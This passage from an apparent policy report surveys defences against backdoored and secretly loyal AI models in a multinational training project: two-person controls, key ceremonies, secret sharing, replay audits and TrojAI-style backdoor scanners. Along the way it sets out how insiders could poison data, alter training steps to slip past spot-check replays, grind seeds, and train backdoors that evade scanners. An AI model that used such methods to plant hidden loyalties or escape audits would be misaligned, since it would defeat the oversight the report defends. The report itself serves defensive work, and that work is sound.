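An attacker may not need to defeat these controls, because every signature could be genuine. Banerjee's best guess is that the easiest way to get a secretly loyal model into use is to give it a real improvement in capability, so that colleagues choose it. Banerjee suggests having several teams contribute their best methods to one shared final training run, so that no team's own model becomes the official one. This would suit a joint project well, although one team's contribution could still include a poisoned dataset.

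### What AI developers say they do

Anthropic argued in 2023 that nobody at an AI company should have permanent access to critical systems. Under its proposal, employees would have to ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. The company said this was common practice at large technology companies and feasible even for small AI laboratories.

In 2025 Anthropic reported that it had adopted two-person control for access to model weights. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval, which expires automatically. For repositories that contain weights or security systems, the company requires signed changes and extra reviews of some changes, and it makes named teams responsible for critical parts. OpenAI said in 2024 that access to storage holding its weights required approval from more than one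 person.

These measures are a good start, but Anthropic designed its standard mainly to stop theft. It covers who may access the weights much more fully than who may change the training data. It also explicitly excludes from its scope insiders working for a state and, more generally, insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. A joint project would have many such insiders, so it would need stronger controls from the start than Anthropic promised in 2025.

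### The keys to the internet's root zone

ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, has used a multinational version of these rules since 2010 to protect the root zone's key signing key. The root zone is the top directory of the Domain Name System, which computers use to find websites, and this master key anchors the signatures that show the directory is genuine. Somebody who could secretly use the key could help direct people to fake websites.

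ICANN keeps the master key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in California and Virginia. IANA, the part of ICANN's work that includes running the root zone, sets out who can use the key in its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). Activating a device requires three of seven "crypto officers". Rebuilding the key from backups after a disaster requires five of seven other people, the recovery key share holders. None of them may be affiliated with ICANN or with Verisign, the American company whose working keys the master key signs.

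IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 officers, seven for each site, and the seven recovery holders. They come from 17 countries, including Chile, China, Tanzania and the US. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, an officer travels to a ceremony once or twice a year, brings the key to a deposit box that holds the device's credentials, and watches the whole procedure. The policy publishes the PIN for every smart card (11223344), so the protection comes from the locks and the witnesses.

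Anyone can check what happened at the ceremony of 12 August 2026, because IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the annotated script, recordings from three cameras, the signing logs, and the signing computer's operating system with its hash. A joint project couldn't publish everything about its model, but it could give each member a similar record whenever it approves a release.

Emergencies have disrupted this arrangement. Davies reports in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* that a safe's lock failed the day before a ceremony in February 2020, and drilling it open took about 20 hours over two days. For the next ceremony, during the Covid pandemic, four of the outside representatives handed their credentials to IANA staff and took part remotely. Three of these credentials are normally enough to activate a device, so the separation between staff and outsiders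 depended that day mostly on people watching remotely.

Changing the key has been slow but successful. The current key took over on 11 October 2026, and ICANN's *Root Zone KSK Rollover* reports no sign of widespread disruption. Wessels and Arends (2026) explain in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that ICANN had planned to change the key every three years, but the first change came a year late, in 2018, and the second took another eight years because of the pandemic and ageing hardware. Small departures from the script are also normal at key ceremonies. One crypto officer wrote on the blog of LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, that a recent ceremony was the first in two years without any.

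A key-signing ceremony works because the task is small. A few people follow a script to sign short files in an afternoon, and experts can say in advance what a correct result looks like. Training a frontier model takes months and thousands of changes, and nobody knows beforehand what the right weights are. The members could use a ceremony to approve a checkpoint or a release, but they could hardly use one to supervise every day of training. They would also want ceremony sites in several countries. Both of ICANN's sites are in the US, so the US government could in principle seize the signing devices, though it would struggle to do so secretly.

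### Six of nine members

Forethought's plan would set a similar threshold for the model itself, requiring six of the nine founders to agree to unlock the encrypted weights. The simplest way to do this is to encrypt the weights once and split the key among the founders.

Shamir's method hides the key in a curve. In a toy version where any two of three members can unlock the secret, the secret is 7 and the curve is the line y = 7 + 4x. The members get one point each, (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two points determine the line, and its height at x = 0 is the secret. A member with a single point learns nothing about the secret, because lines through that point can have any height at x = 0. To require six of nine members, the method uses a curve with a more complicated equation, which takes six points to determine.

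If k of n members must agree, k can open the weights by colluding, and n − k + 1 can block everyone else. With six of nine:

- Members needed to unlock: 6
- Members needed to block: 9 − 6 + 1 = 4

The US would have a majority of the votes but only one of the nine shares. The five Five Eyes countries together would have five shares, one too few to unlock the weights but enough to stop the others from unlocking them. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could also block if they acted together. Raising the threshold to eight would make collusion much harder, but then any two members could keep the model locked, even if everyone else urgently wanted to unlock a corrected version.

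The lock protects the finished weights in storage, though Forethought proposes it only if it is technically feasible. When six members unlock the weights to run the model, the data centre has a usable copy in its machines' memory, and the host state may be able to take it. The separate kill switches are for this situation.

The lock offers very little protection against tampering during training, because the machines have to read and change the weights at every step. If E's insider poisons the data in the first month, the members will lock away a poisoned model, and six of them may later unlock it in good faith.

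### The intern at ByteDance

A well-known case of insider sabotage in AI training happened at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024. ByteDance accused Tian of altering code to attack colleagues' training runs that June and July, out of anger over how the team shared its resources. TechNode (2024) reported that ByteDance sued for 8 million yuan (1.1 million dollars) and said the sabotage had affected a research project but no official projects. Fortune (2024) described rumours of up to 10 million dollars in damage, and ByteDance called such figures greatly exaggerated.

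A court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and forfeit all wages, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), which bases its report on a ruling that Bloomberg saw. ByteDance has appealed, and the case was still open in October, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

That month Tian gave a different account on a podcast. Tian said another intern had been shutting down other people's programs, so Tian had an AI model write a program to stall or stop that intern's jobs. Tian said this happened about five times in ten days and affected nobody else's work. Five former colleagues then published a far more serious account under their own names, alleging that the sabotage began in March and hit two projects. 君泽's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) presents both accounts. The table lists some of the changes the colleagues describe and the controls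 that would probably have caught them.

| Alleged change | Effect | Likely control |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to a shared model's weights | Training runs that used those weights kept failing | Checking the weights' hash before every run |
| Files in PyTorch, the training software, replaced using administrator rights, with the old dates restored | Failures looked like random faults | Machines that run only signed software; a second person for administrator commands |
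| Training steps secretly doubled while the logs showed normal values | Training became unstable for no visible reason | Checking the installed code's hash; measuring from separate equipment |
| The order of the data made to depend on the time of day | Engineers couldn't reproduce a failure | Checking the installed code's hash |

Code review alone would probably have missed most of this, because the alleged changes were made to files already on the machines and never went through review. Hash checks would have been much more useful. According to 快科技's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026), one team got its training working again just by downloading the original weights again. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns looking for the cause of the other failures and made no breakthrough until 30 July. The outlet stresses that these are one side's allegations.

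If the colleagues are right, an intern disrupted an important project for about four months, even though the training kept failing and people were looking for the cause. A member-state insider planting a backdoor would want the training to go well, so nobody would have a reason to look.

### Faults that reviewers miss

In 2024 an attacker came close to putting a backdoor into a large share of the world's Linux servers through xz-utils, a free compression program. Someone using the name Jia Tan started contributing useful code in 2021. Other accounts, probably part of the same operation, pressed the program's overworked maintainer to accept more help, and Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish new versions. The malicious code was hidden in files that looked like test data, and part of the script that activated it was in the packaged releases but not in the public repository. Andres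 Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in March 2024 after noticing that logins were taking about half a second too long. By then it had reached mostly test versions of the major Linux systems.

The xz project had no real two-person control, because Jia Tan could publish a release alone. In the five-state project, D's engineers would have compiled the public source code themselves and noticed that the result didn't match the release. But the attacker could have put the whole script in the repository instead, and a busy reviewer might well have approved it because it came from a colleague with years of good work. A member state can build that trust openly, just by sending excellent engineers.

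Even careful reviewers miss many bad changes. If each reviewer had a 37% chance of noticing a bad change, as in the experiment with a hidden component in a model's design, two independent reviews would still let through about 40% of such changes. The project could measure its own rate by occasionally submitting deliberately faulty changes and counting how many the reviewers stop. This would also make rejections more routine, so a reviewer from A could reject E's code without seeming to accuse E.

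### Overrides, AI-written code and delay

Every approval system needs exceptions for emergencies, and senior staff usually control them. At xAI, the person who changed Grok's instructions in May 2025 bypassed the review process. Anthropic's 2025 report lists reducing the "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as work still to do. A joint project could have its software alert all five states to any change made with an emergency override, and cancel the change after a day unless a second state approves it.

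Reading the code is becoming harder as AI writes more of it. Banerjee and Aarne cite technology companies reporting that AI wrote 25% to 30% of their new code, and the creator of the coding program Claude Code saying that it wrote all of his in December 2025. AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers. Suppose 300 engineers in the five-state project each produce 2,000 lines a day with AI's help, and a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour:

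300 × 2,000 ÷ 400 = 1,500 hours of reading a day

That would keep nearly 190 people busy full time, or almost a fifth of the staff, and double that with two reviews.

AI could review the code as well. Anthropic already uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. In a joint project, the choice of reviewer matters a lot, because an earlier version of the joint model might have a secret loyalty and approve code that passes it on to its successor. Each state could run a different model over every change and refer anything suspicious to human reviewers, who could otherwise concentrate on the small part of the code that handles data, reward settings and weights. This is probably the best compromise available, but it relies on the AI reviewers to recognise when code that seems unrelated affects one of those parts.

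Approvals also take time, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that the lost productivity discourages companies from adopting many of these controls. If the project's 100,000 accelerators cost $2 an hour each, stopping them for 12 hours while an approver in another time zone sleeps costs $2.4 million. Engineers facing that bill will look for ways around the rule. The project can avoid some of the cost by letting any one person pause a run or return it to the last signed checkpoint, and requiring a second state's approval only to continue with something new.

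## Repeating the training to check it

Signatures on a checkpoint show who approved it, but not that the approved data and code produced it. Another member could check this with a replay audit, which re-runs recorded training steps and compares the results with the record. But even untampered training usually gives slightly different weights on different machines, and an attacker can hide tampering among those differences.

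### Why the same recipe gives different weights

The cause is the same rounding that can switch on a backdoor during compilation: (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. Take a = 65,504, b = −65,504 and c = 1:

- (a + b) + c = 0 + 1 = 1
- a + (b + c) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

The exact value of b + c is −65,503. But numbers of that size are 32 apart in this format, so the computer rounds the result back to −65,504 and the 1 disappears.

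Training consists largely of very long sums, which a GPU splits among thousands of small processing units. Different GPUs split them differently. When Badash and colleagues ran a short sum whose exact value is 0.002 on two Nvidia GPUs, the A100 returned 0.0020 and the L40S returned 0. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so such errors build up.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same model on three types of GPU with the same software and the same random seed (the number that fixes all the random choices). They also turned on the settings that are supposed to remove randomness, but the weights still differed. Models trained this way can be about equally accurate overall but give quite different answers to individual questions.

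*Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes repeatable training from bitwise reproducible training. Training is repeatable if the same machine with the same software always gives the same result. It is bitwise reproducible only if different machines also give that result, down to the last bit.

Repeatable training is no longer very hard. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran finished language models and got identical bits, even on different physical cards, whenever the type of GPU, the software versions, the number of requests processed together and a few other settings were the same. The only exceptions were some routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. The Chinese company DeepSeek has made its pre-training, post-training and everyday use of a model repeatable, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the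 loss of speed as minimal.

Two data centres with the same chips and software could probably train bit-for-bit identical copies of the joint model. But they would have the same supplier, and if that supplier had tampered with the firmware, both might produce the same tampered model.

### Early schemes that allowed small differences

The first practical checks accepted small differences. In proof-of-learning, which dates from 2021, the trainer saves checkpoints during training. A checker repeats the training between some of them and accepts the record if the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones. Srivastava and colleagues recount that other researchers soon found ways to forge these records, because a margin that allows for rounding errors also leaves room for false results.

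Proof-of-training-data, a method from 2023, works because a model briefly memorizes text it has just trained on. The checker tests whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the data that supposedly came just before it. A pass is decent evidence that the trainer used the declared data. But Liu and Sharma (2026) found in *Training Witnesses* that the test can't reliably detect extra data, which is what someone poisoning the model would add.

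Srivastava and colleagues eliminated the margin. Their trainer calculates with more digits than the final weights need and rounds regularly. When a result is close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, the trainer records which way it went. An auditor with a different GPU copies that choice, so the auditor's weights match exactly. The method worked on three types of GPU for models with 23 million and 117 million parameters, which are very small by current standards.

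### Bitwise comparison at ByteDance

ByteDance now compares training runs bit by bit in production, though to find bugs and faulty chips, not sabotage. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on about a thousand GPUs that triggered an alarm after more than 3,000 steps. Engineers investigated for five days without success. A rare bug had corrupted a few numbers on one GPU, and at first the model's loss differed from that of a correct run by only 0.00001.

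OpGuard takes a small fingerprint of the numbers going into and out of each operation in two runs, and looks for the first operation where the fingerprints differ. It found this bug in about 15 minutes. In eight months it helped diagnose 20 production failures, and it also found 21 faulty machines that had passed the manufacturers' own tests.

Exact comparison mattered a lot. When Zhou and colleagues stopped controlling harmless randomness and instead ignored differences of up to 0.001, they located only 7 of the 20 faults precisely. OpGuard slows training by about 1% when it monitors only the communication between machines, and nearly doubles the training time when it checks every operation. The largest jobs used 512 chips.

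OpGuard describes a fault in a run on 1,024 machines that disappeared when engineers repeated the run on 512, because the smaller run happened to leave out the faulty machine. Tampering that affects only a few machines could disappear in the same way. A joint project should therefore record fingerprints during the original run, so that a clean replay of a tampered run would not match them. OpGuard's fingerprints are simple checksums that an attacker could imitate, so the project would need cryptographic hashes instead.

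### Open-1B, a model anyone can replay

In September 2026 the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens. Its training is bitwise reproducible on very different machines. To make it reproducible, Donaghy and colleagues had to fix three things.

Gensyn's software library, RepOps, adds numbers in the same order on every chip. Some chips can multiply and add in one operation that rounds once, while others round twice, so RepOps makes them all round twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes the other chips do the same. It also calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, because every type of chip has its own random number generator.

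In ordinary training, the order of the data depends on how many machines share the work. Open-1B instead uses the seed and the list of data files to define a single sequence of passages, which the GPUs take in turn. With R GPUs, GPU r takes every passage whose position leaves a remainder of r when divided by R. A single computer can later go through the same passages in the same order.

Finally, the cluster produced a hash at every step of the weights, the text it had just processed and the other numbers needed to continue training. This took about 6 seconds, while a whole step typically took 28 seconds for most of the run.

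The run took 80,957 steps and 27.8 days on 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs. To check a step, the audit program does the work of all 48 GPUs one after another, combines the results in the order the cluster used, updates the weights and compares the hash. The program runs on an ordinary PC processor, a Mac or a consumer graphics card. Gensyn also published the data, the training code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

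A single H100 would take roughly 18 minutes to do a typical step and about three years to do the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check a few steps each. Five governments could divide up the steps much more easily.

The main drawback is speed. A standard version of the same training ran 5.2 times faster on 48 GPUs and 6.8 times faster on eight, not counting the time spent on hashing. Hashing widens the gap on 48 GPUs to about 6.7 times, though Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of that extra time by calculating the hashes on the GPUs. Open-1B also scored lower than a comparable model from Ai2 on a set of ten tests (50.1% against 61.5%), mainly because Gensyn could afford only a tenth as much training text.

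Being able to check one supplier's chips with another's is very useful for a joint project. If tampered firmware on the Nvidia machines had changed a training step, a Mac repeating it would get a different hash. But RepOps is proprietary, and a tampered copy could give the same wrong answer on every machine. Each state would therefore want to write its own version from published rules, for the same reason that diverse double-compiling needs a second compiler.

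Badash and colleagues offer a way to avoid the slowdown. They worked out how three generations of Nvidia GPUs round and add when multiplying matrices, which is most of the computation in training, and wrote a program that imitates this on an ordinary processor. It matched the GPUs exactly in all their tests. The trainer could then run at full speed, and the auditor would need to know only which type of GPU was used. However, the program doesn't cover other operations or the way a large cluster combines its results.

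### Training Witnesses and its trust assumptions

Liu and Sharma's system, also from September 2026, is much faster because its fingerprint of the weights needs less computation and it replays only a few steps. It multiplies each row of weights by a fixed set of random numbers and hashes the resulting sums. Any change to a row that leaves all l of its sums the same must alter at least l + 1 weights in that row.

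Each training step then goes like this:

1. The system records fingerprints of the weights and of the optimizer's state (running averages that training uses to decide how far to move each weight), along with a hash of the text for this step.
2. The trainer carries out the step, and the system records the new fingerprints.
3. The system calculates a random-looking number from everything recorded so far. In 1% of cases, this number selects the step for a replay, and the system runs the declared training program on the same inputs and compares the results.

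The trainer records its results in a hash-chained log. The number depends on results already in the log, so the trainer can't limit its cheating to steps that won't be replayed.

With a 2-billion-parameter model on two GPUs, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. In smaller experiments, replaying 1% of training steps was almost certain to catch text inserted, removed or substituted in the amounts poisoning would require.

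The trust assumptions are harder to accept. The trainer may control the training script, data, memory and storage, and the checking program also runs on the trainer's machine. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code to protect it, and assume that the trainer can't forge, extract or modify it. That may be reasonable for their intended use, academics competing on a public leaderboard, but it is a poor assumption about an intelligence service whose own country hosts the data centre.

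The mathematical guarantee also has a gap. If a change to the weights leaves the fingerprint intact, a replay can catch it only by comparing one randomly chosen weight, so a small change would probably pass. Liu and Sharma tried to construct such changes in a 100-million-parameter model, and the fingerprints caught all the attempts they report. A project with bitwise reproducible training could close the gap by hashing all the weights, as Open-1B does.

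The five states could also do without the scrambled program. State E's data centre would publish the hash for each step, and the other four states would then draw a random number together. If the step was selected, E would have to hand over everything needed to replay it.

### The odds of catching an altered step

Suppose the project replays 1% of the steps at random, and a replay always exposes an altered step. If somebody alters k steps, the chance of catching at least one is:

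1 − 0.99^k

| Altered steps | Chance of catching at least one | Share of steps to replay for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 250 | 92% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.3% |

In the five-state project, which has 200,000 steps of 50 million tokens each, this means 2,000 replays. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents would fill less than 1% of a single step. An insider who secretly added them all to one step would have a 99% chance of escaping detection, though the poison may work less well when concentrated. Adding one document to each of 250 steps would work better but would probably get the insider caught.

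An attacker could also swap in a poisoned checkpoint by altering just one step. The project could make this much harder by measuring how far the weights move at every step, since a swap would probably cause a sudden jump. The attacker could make the change gradually instead, but would then have to alter more steps.

Storage is manageable if the members make the draw soon after each step. Each snapshot takes 16 terabytes, so keeping the starting points of all 2,000 selected steps takes 32,000 terabytes, a hundredth of what a full record would need. The data centre could delete each snapshot after its replay.

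A mismatch would not prove sabotage. ByteDance's 21 faulty machines produced wrong numbers without any attack, and the members of a project with 100,000 accelerators should expect some accidental mismatches. They could repeat the step on the suspect machine to see whether the error comes back, but an insider could make tampering look like a faulty chip.

### A second training run by another member

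State B could instead repeat all of the training in its own data centre. If training takes 100 days, one ordinary run on the project's 100,000 accelerators costs $480 million, again at $2 per accelerator-hour.

| Arrangement | Computing cost |
|---|---|
| One ordinary run | $480 million |
| One run with random replays, at 1.19 times the cost | $570 million |
| Two ordinary runs | $960 million |
| One run at Open-1B's speed, before any replays | $2.5 billion |

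These figures are rough, since nobody has tested Training Witnesses or RepOps on close to 100,000 accelerators. Still, making training reproducible on every kind of machine would, at today's speeds, take more compute than training the model twice.

A second run also spreads the project's secrets. B's data centre would need all of the data, filters and code, including any confidential files that E was willing to show to only one host. It would also end up with a complete model, and that extra copy would undermine a shared lock on the weights like the one in Forethought's plan.

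Spot checks have a milder version of the same problem. Replaying even one step requires all of the model's weights at that point, so a check near the end of training gives the checker an almost finished model. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes replaying random samples of the record on computers with no outside connections, which would help keep the weights from leaking.

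The value of a second run depends on whether its weights exactly match those of the first. If states A and B get identical weights, then either neither changed anything or both made exactly the same change, which is very unlikely for two rivals.

Now suppose B used different chips, the weights differ, and the two models score 80.1% and 80.3% on the same tests. Two honest runs could easily give this result, but so could one honest run and one with a backdoor, since poisoned models have scored about as well as clean ones in experiments. The similar scores would rule out only large mistakes or crude sabotage.

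B's model could still be useful. If A's staff had secretly added something to the declared recipe, B's model wouldn't contain it, and the members could release B's version. But then they would have to trust B. The members could also look at the questions on which the two models disagree, although models trained without tampering disagree on many questions too.

If training is bitwise reproducible and the weights still differ, the members can find the step where the two runs first differed. Srivastava and colleagues use a binary search for this. A and B compare their hashes from halfway through the run. If the hashes match, the first difference is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. They keep halving the range until one step is left. With 200,000 steps this takes at most 18 comparisons, and C, D and E then need to replay only that step to see whose result is wrong.

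### Proofs instead of replays

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that the trainer followed the recipe without revealing the data or the weights to anyone else. Garg, Goel and colleagues, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, defined what such a proof should guarantee but noted that general-purpose methods would take impractically long. Srivastava and colleagues mention a system from 2024 that needed 22 minutes to train an image classifier on one batch of 16 inputs.

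The technology has improved. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes less than a second per training step for a 10-million-parameter model. But if the time grew in proportion to model size, a trillion-parameter model would need up to 28 hours for each of its 200,000 steps, and each step would also process far more text. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) are more optimistic about frontier models in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Their design relies on dedicated hardware, and Liu and Sharma describe it as a sketch.

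Another kind of proof takes less computation, and the amount doesn't depend on the number of training steps. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that it certifies only that the weights reach a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies the idea to language models. A trainer could use this to prove that a secret model is as good as advertised, but it is little help against tampering because a model with a backdoor could get the same score.

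### Reinforcement learning with outside tools

Exact replay is harder in the later stages of training. In reinforcement learning the model trains on its own scored attempts at tasks, so a tiny rounding difference can change one word of the training data and then everything that follows it.

Engineers can already make these runs repeatable if the model answers each question in a single response. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains how to do this with verl, an open-source training library. The method typically lowers throughput by 10% to 30%, and by more if another model does the scoring. The paper recommends it for debugging and research but not for production training.

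The method doesn't work for agents that take several turns and use outside tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Tool calls take a different amount of time in each run, so requests reach the model in a different order. verl's developers consider this inherent to such tasks. The tools may also give different answers the second time, because a website has changed or a program has crashed.

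The project could get around part of this by recording every word from the model and every reply from a tool, and treating the finished conversations as data. Auditors could then replay just the training on those conversations. They could also check that the model wrote the words attributed to it. Cankaya's method for this second check requires the operator to record only one extra number per calculation, the number of requests the GPU was processing together.

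Another option is software whose results don't depend on how many requests it handles at once. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an early version of such software lowered throughput by 61.5% and a later one by about 34%. *Detent* (2026) now makes the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them agree exactly, at close to normal speed.

But auditors can't regenerate the tools' replies. Suppose State E's staff run the server that tests the model's code during training. They could make it approve code with a certain security hole, and the record would still accurately show what the server had sent. The other members could rerun the code tests if they had a copy of the server's software, but they couldn't reproduce last month's search results.

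### When the declared recipe is poisoned

Even if every step matches, the members learn only that the training followed the declared recipe. If E's archivist put 250 poisoned documents into the approved data, every faithful replay trains on them too and produces the same backdoor. A replay also reproduces any architectural backdoor in the approved code.

A full audit can show that the cause of any bias is somewhere in the published data or code, but someone would still have to find it, and Open-1B's data contain 332 million documents. Donaghy and colleagues therefore overstate what an audit can do when they write that it lets people be "absolutely certain which biases may be present" in a model.

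An insider could also tamper with the choices that go into the recipe. If one insider picks the random seed alone, they could try many seeds, at least in the late stages of training, which take less compute. They could then declare the seed that produced the model most favourable to E, and every replay would match. The members can prevent this by each choosing a secret number, exchanging hashes of the numbers before revealing them, and calculating the seed from all five.

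Replay audits would still make tampering riskier. An insider would have to put the poison into data or code that somebody signed and others can search for years afterwards, instead of making changes that leave no trace in the record. The audits would also give an innocent host some protection. If the training took place in E's data centre and every step matched on the other states' machines, E could show that its technicians had not altered the run, though E's archivist would remain under suspicion.

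## Searching the finished model for backdoors

Replaying the training can't expose poison in data that every member approved, so the members would also want to examine the finished model. The biggest test of this approach is TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started in 2020. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe some very high detection scores but are pessimistic about large language models.

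TrojAI assumed a buyer who gets a model from an untrusted supplier and can't see how the supplier trained it. Members of a joint project would know much more about the training, but they would have a far larger model to search.

### TrojAI's hidden tests

NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for the tests and put backdoors, which TrojAI calls trojans, in about half of them. The models ranged from networks of a few layers that classified PDF files as safe or malicious to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

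In each round, the competing teams got a set of labelled models to practise on. They then sent their detection software to NIST, which ran it offline on models the teams had never seen, so that nobody could examine the test models by hand. The software had to return a probability that each model contained a backdoor.

The main score, AUC, is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen tampered model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and 1.0 means every tampered model ranked above every clean one. But AUC measures only the ranking. If a detector gave the joint model a 0.6 probability of tampering, the members would still have to decide whether that was high, and they would have few comparable models to judge by.

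### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for traces of a backdoor in the weights without running the model:

1. Collect many models that are known to be clean or tampered.
2. Summarise each layer of each model with a few numbers, such as its largest weight, its average weight and how widely the weights vary.
3. Train a small classifier to tell the clean models from the tampered ones using these numbers.
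4. Give the classifier the same numbers for the suspect model.

The traces are easiest to understand in an image classifier. Its last layer has one row of weights for each possible answer. A trigger has to push every kind of image towards the same answer, so that answer's row tends to build up large positive weights. Suppose the five rows of a small classifier add up to 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3 and 6.4. A standard test for outliers, Dixon's Q, divides the gap next to the suspicious value by the whole range:

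(6.4 − 2.3) ÷ (6.4 − 1.9) = 0.91

With five values, anything above about 0.71 is unusual at the 5% level, so an inspector would look at the fifth answer more closely.

Two networks can do the same calculation with their neurons in a different order, which makes their weights harder to compare. Sorting the weights first helped a lot when each model had started from its own random weights, raising the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one set of handwritten-digit classifiers. When all the models had started from the same pre-trained model, sorting was unnecessary and usually made the results worse.

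Weight analysis is fast, but it needs those labelled models, and the members of a joint project can hardly train hundreds of frontier models, half of them with backdoors, to supply them. The method also tends to get worse as models grow, because an attacker can spread small changes across more places in a large network.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tries to work out the trigger from the model's behaviour. For an image classifier, it goes roughly like this:

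1. Choose an answer that the attacker might want, and some ordinary images that should get other answers.
2. Add the same small patch to all the images.
3. Calculate how a slight change to each part of the patch would affect the probability of the chosen answer, and adjust the patch to raise it.
4. Repeat until the patch produces that answer reliably, while keeping it as small as possible.
5. Do the same for the other possible answers. If one of them needs a much smaller patch than the rest, the model may have a backdoor.

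Triggers are harder to find in text because a word can't be changed by a small amount. PICCOLO, a method from Purdue University and its partners, treats the unknown trigger word as a mixture of every word in the vocabulary and adjusts the proportions. It reached an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 language classifiers, which do tasks such as judging whether a review is positive.

The search can also take a long time. Existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours to check one object detector (a model that finds and labels several objects in a picture), while TrojAI allowed ten minutes. The Purdue team cut this to a few minutes by quickly dropping the least promising combinations.

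The table gives some of the results Reese and colleagues list for the two approaches. A few methods in the last column look for signs of a trigger without fully reconstructing it.

| Type of model | Models in the test set | Weight analysis (AUC) | Trigger inversion (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, February 2021 | 288 | not listed | 0.93 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
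| Agents in a simple game, July 2023 | 238 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 240 | 0.95 | not listed |
| Android malware detectors, November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | not listed | 1.00 |

These scores probably overstate how well the detectors work. Teams tuned their software to each round, and many early detectors did badly on models from other rounds. Some were very sensitive to details such as how fast the suspect model had learned. NIST also left out models whose backdoors didn't work reliably enough.

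A member-state insider who knew which scanner the project used could try to train a backdoor that evades it. One TrojAI team developed a method called GRASP that does this for trigger inversion without making the backdoor less effective. Secret scanners from each state would help, just as secret filters would with the data. Combining detectors from several TrojAI teams worked better than combining those from a single team, although the advantage was less consistent on a second hidden set.

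### Perfect scores on twelve language models

The perfect score for language models seems to conflict with the final report's warning that such models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". This is mostly explained by what the test covered.

The winning method, BAIT, looks for the planted response rather than the trigger. For every token in the vocabulary, it adds that token to the end of each of a set of ordinary prompts and checks what the model predicts next. In a clean model, the continuation depends on the prompt. If someone has trained the model to produce a fixed sentence, adding the first word of that sentence tends to make the model predict the rest with unusually high probability, whatever the prompt was. On a wider set of 125 language models, BAIT averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods.

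This works well if the backdoor produces a fixed sentence, as in those tests. But State E would more likely want security holes in code or slightly worse advice for State A, and neither has a fixed wording. The TrojAI paper also describes newer backdoors triggered by a whole topic, such as computer science, so there may be no particular word for trigger inversion to find.

Twelve models is also a very small test. If six of them were tampered with, a detector that misses 39% of such models would still have a 5% chance of catching all six:

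0.61⁶ ≈ 5%

The TrojAI researchers later tested the four detectors that had scored perfectly on 12 more models, whose backdoors worked less reliably. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. In the question-answering round, however, weaker backdoors had been almost as easy to find as strong ones. Weak backdoors matter because a member state may be satisfied with one that works only some of the time. Even a low success rate could do a lot of damage if a rival's ministry uses the model thousands of times a day.

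The programme didn't test agents, reasoning models or anything close to the size of a frontier model.

### Microsoft's scanners

In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner for language models that looks for memory leaks and attention anomalies, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*. In a memory leak, a model repeats parts of its training data, which may include the poisoned examples. Attention is the mechanism that sets how strongly each word influences the processing of the others. TrojAI teams had already noticed that in BERT, an older language model, a trigger word attracts most of the attention whatever the rest of the text is about.

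The scanner needs the model's weights, which the members of a joint project would have. It doesn't repair the model, so the main option after an alarm is to discard it. According to AI News, the method gives up formal guarantees in exchange for the ability to check many models. That tradeoff is reasonable for a website with thousands of free models, where discarding one is a small loss. A joint project has only one model, which may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and its members would want much stronger evidence before discarding it.

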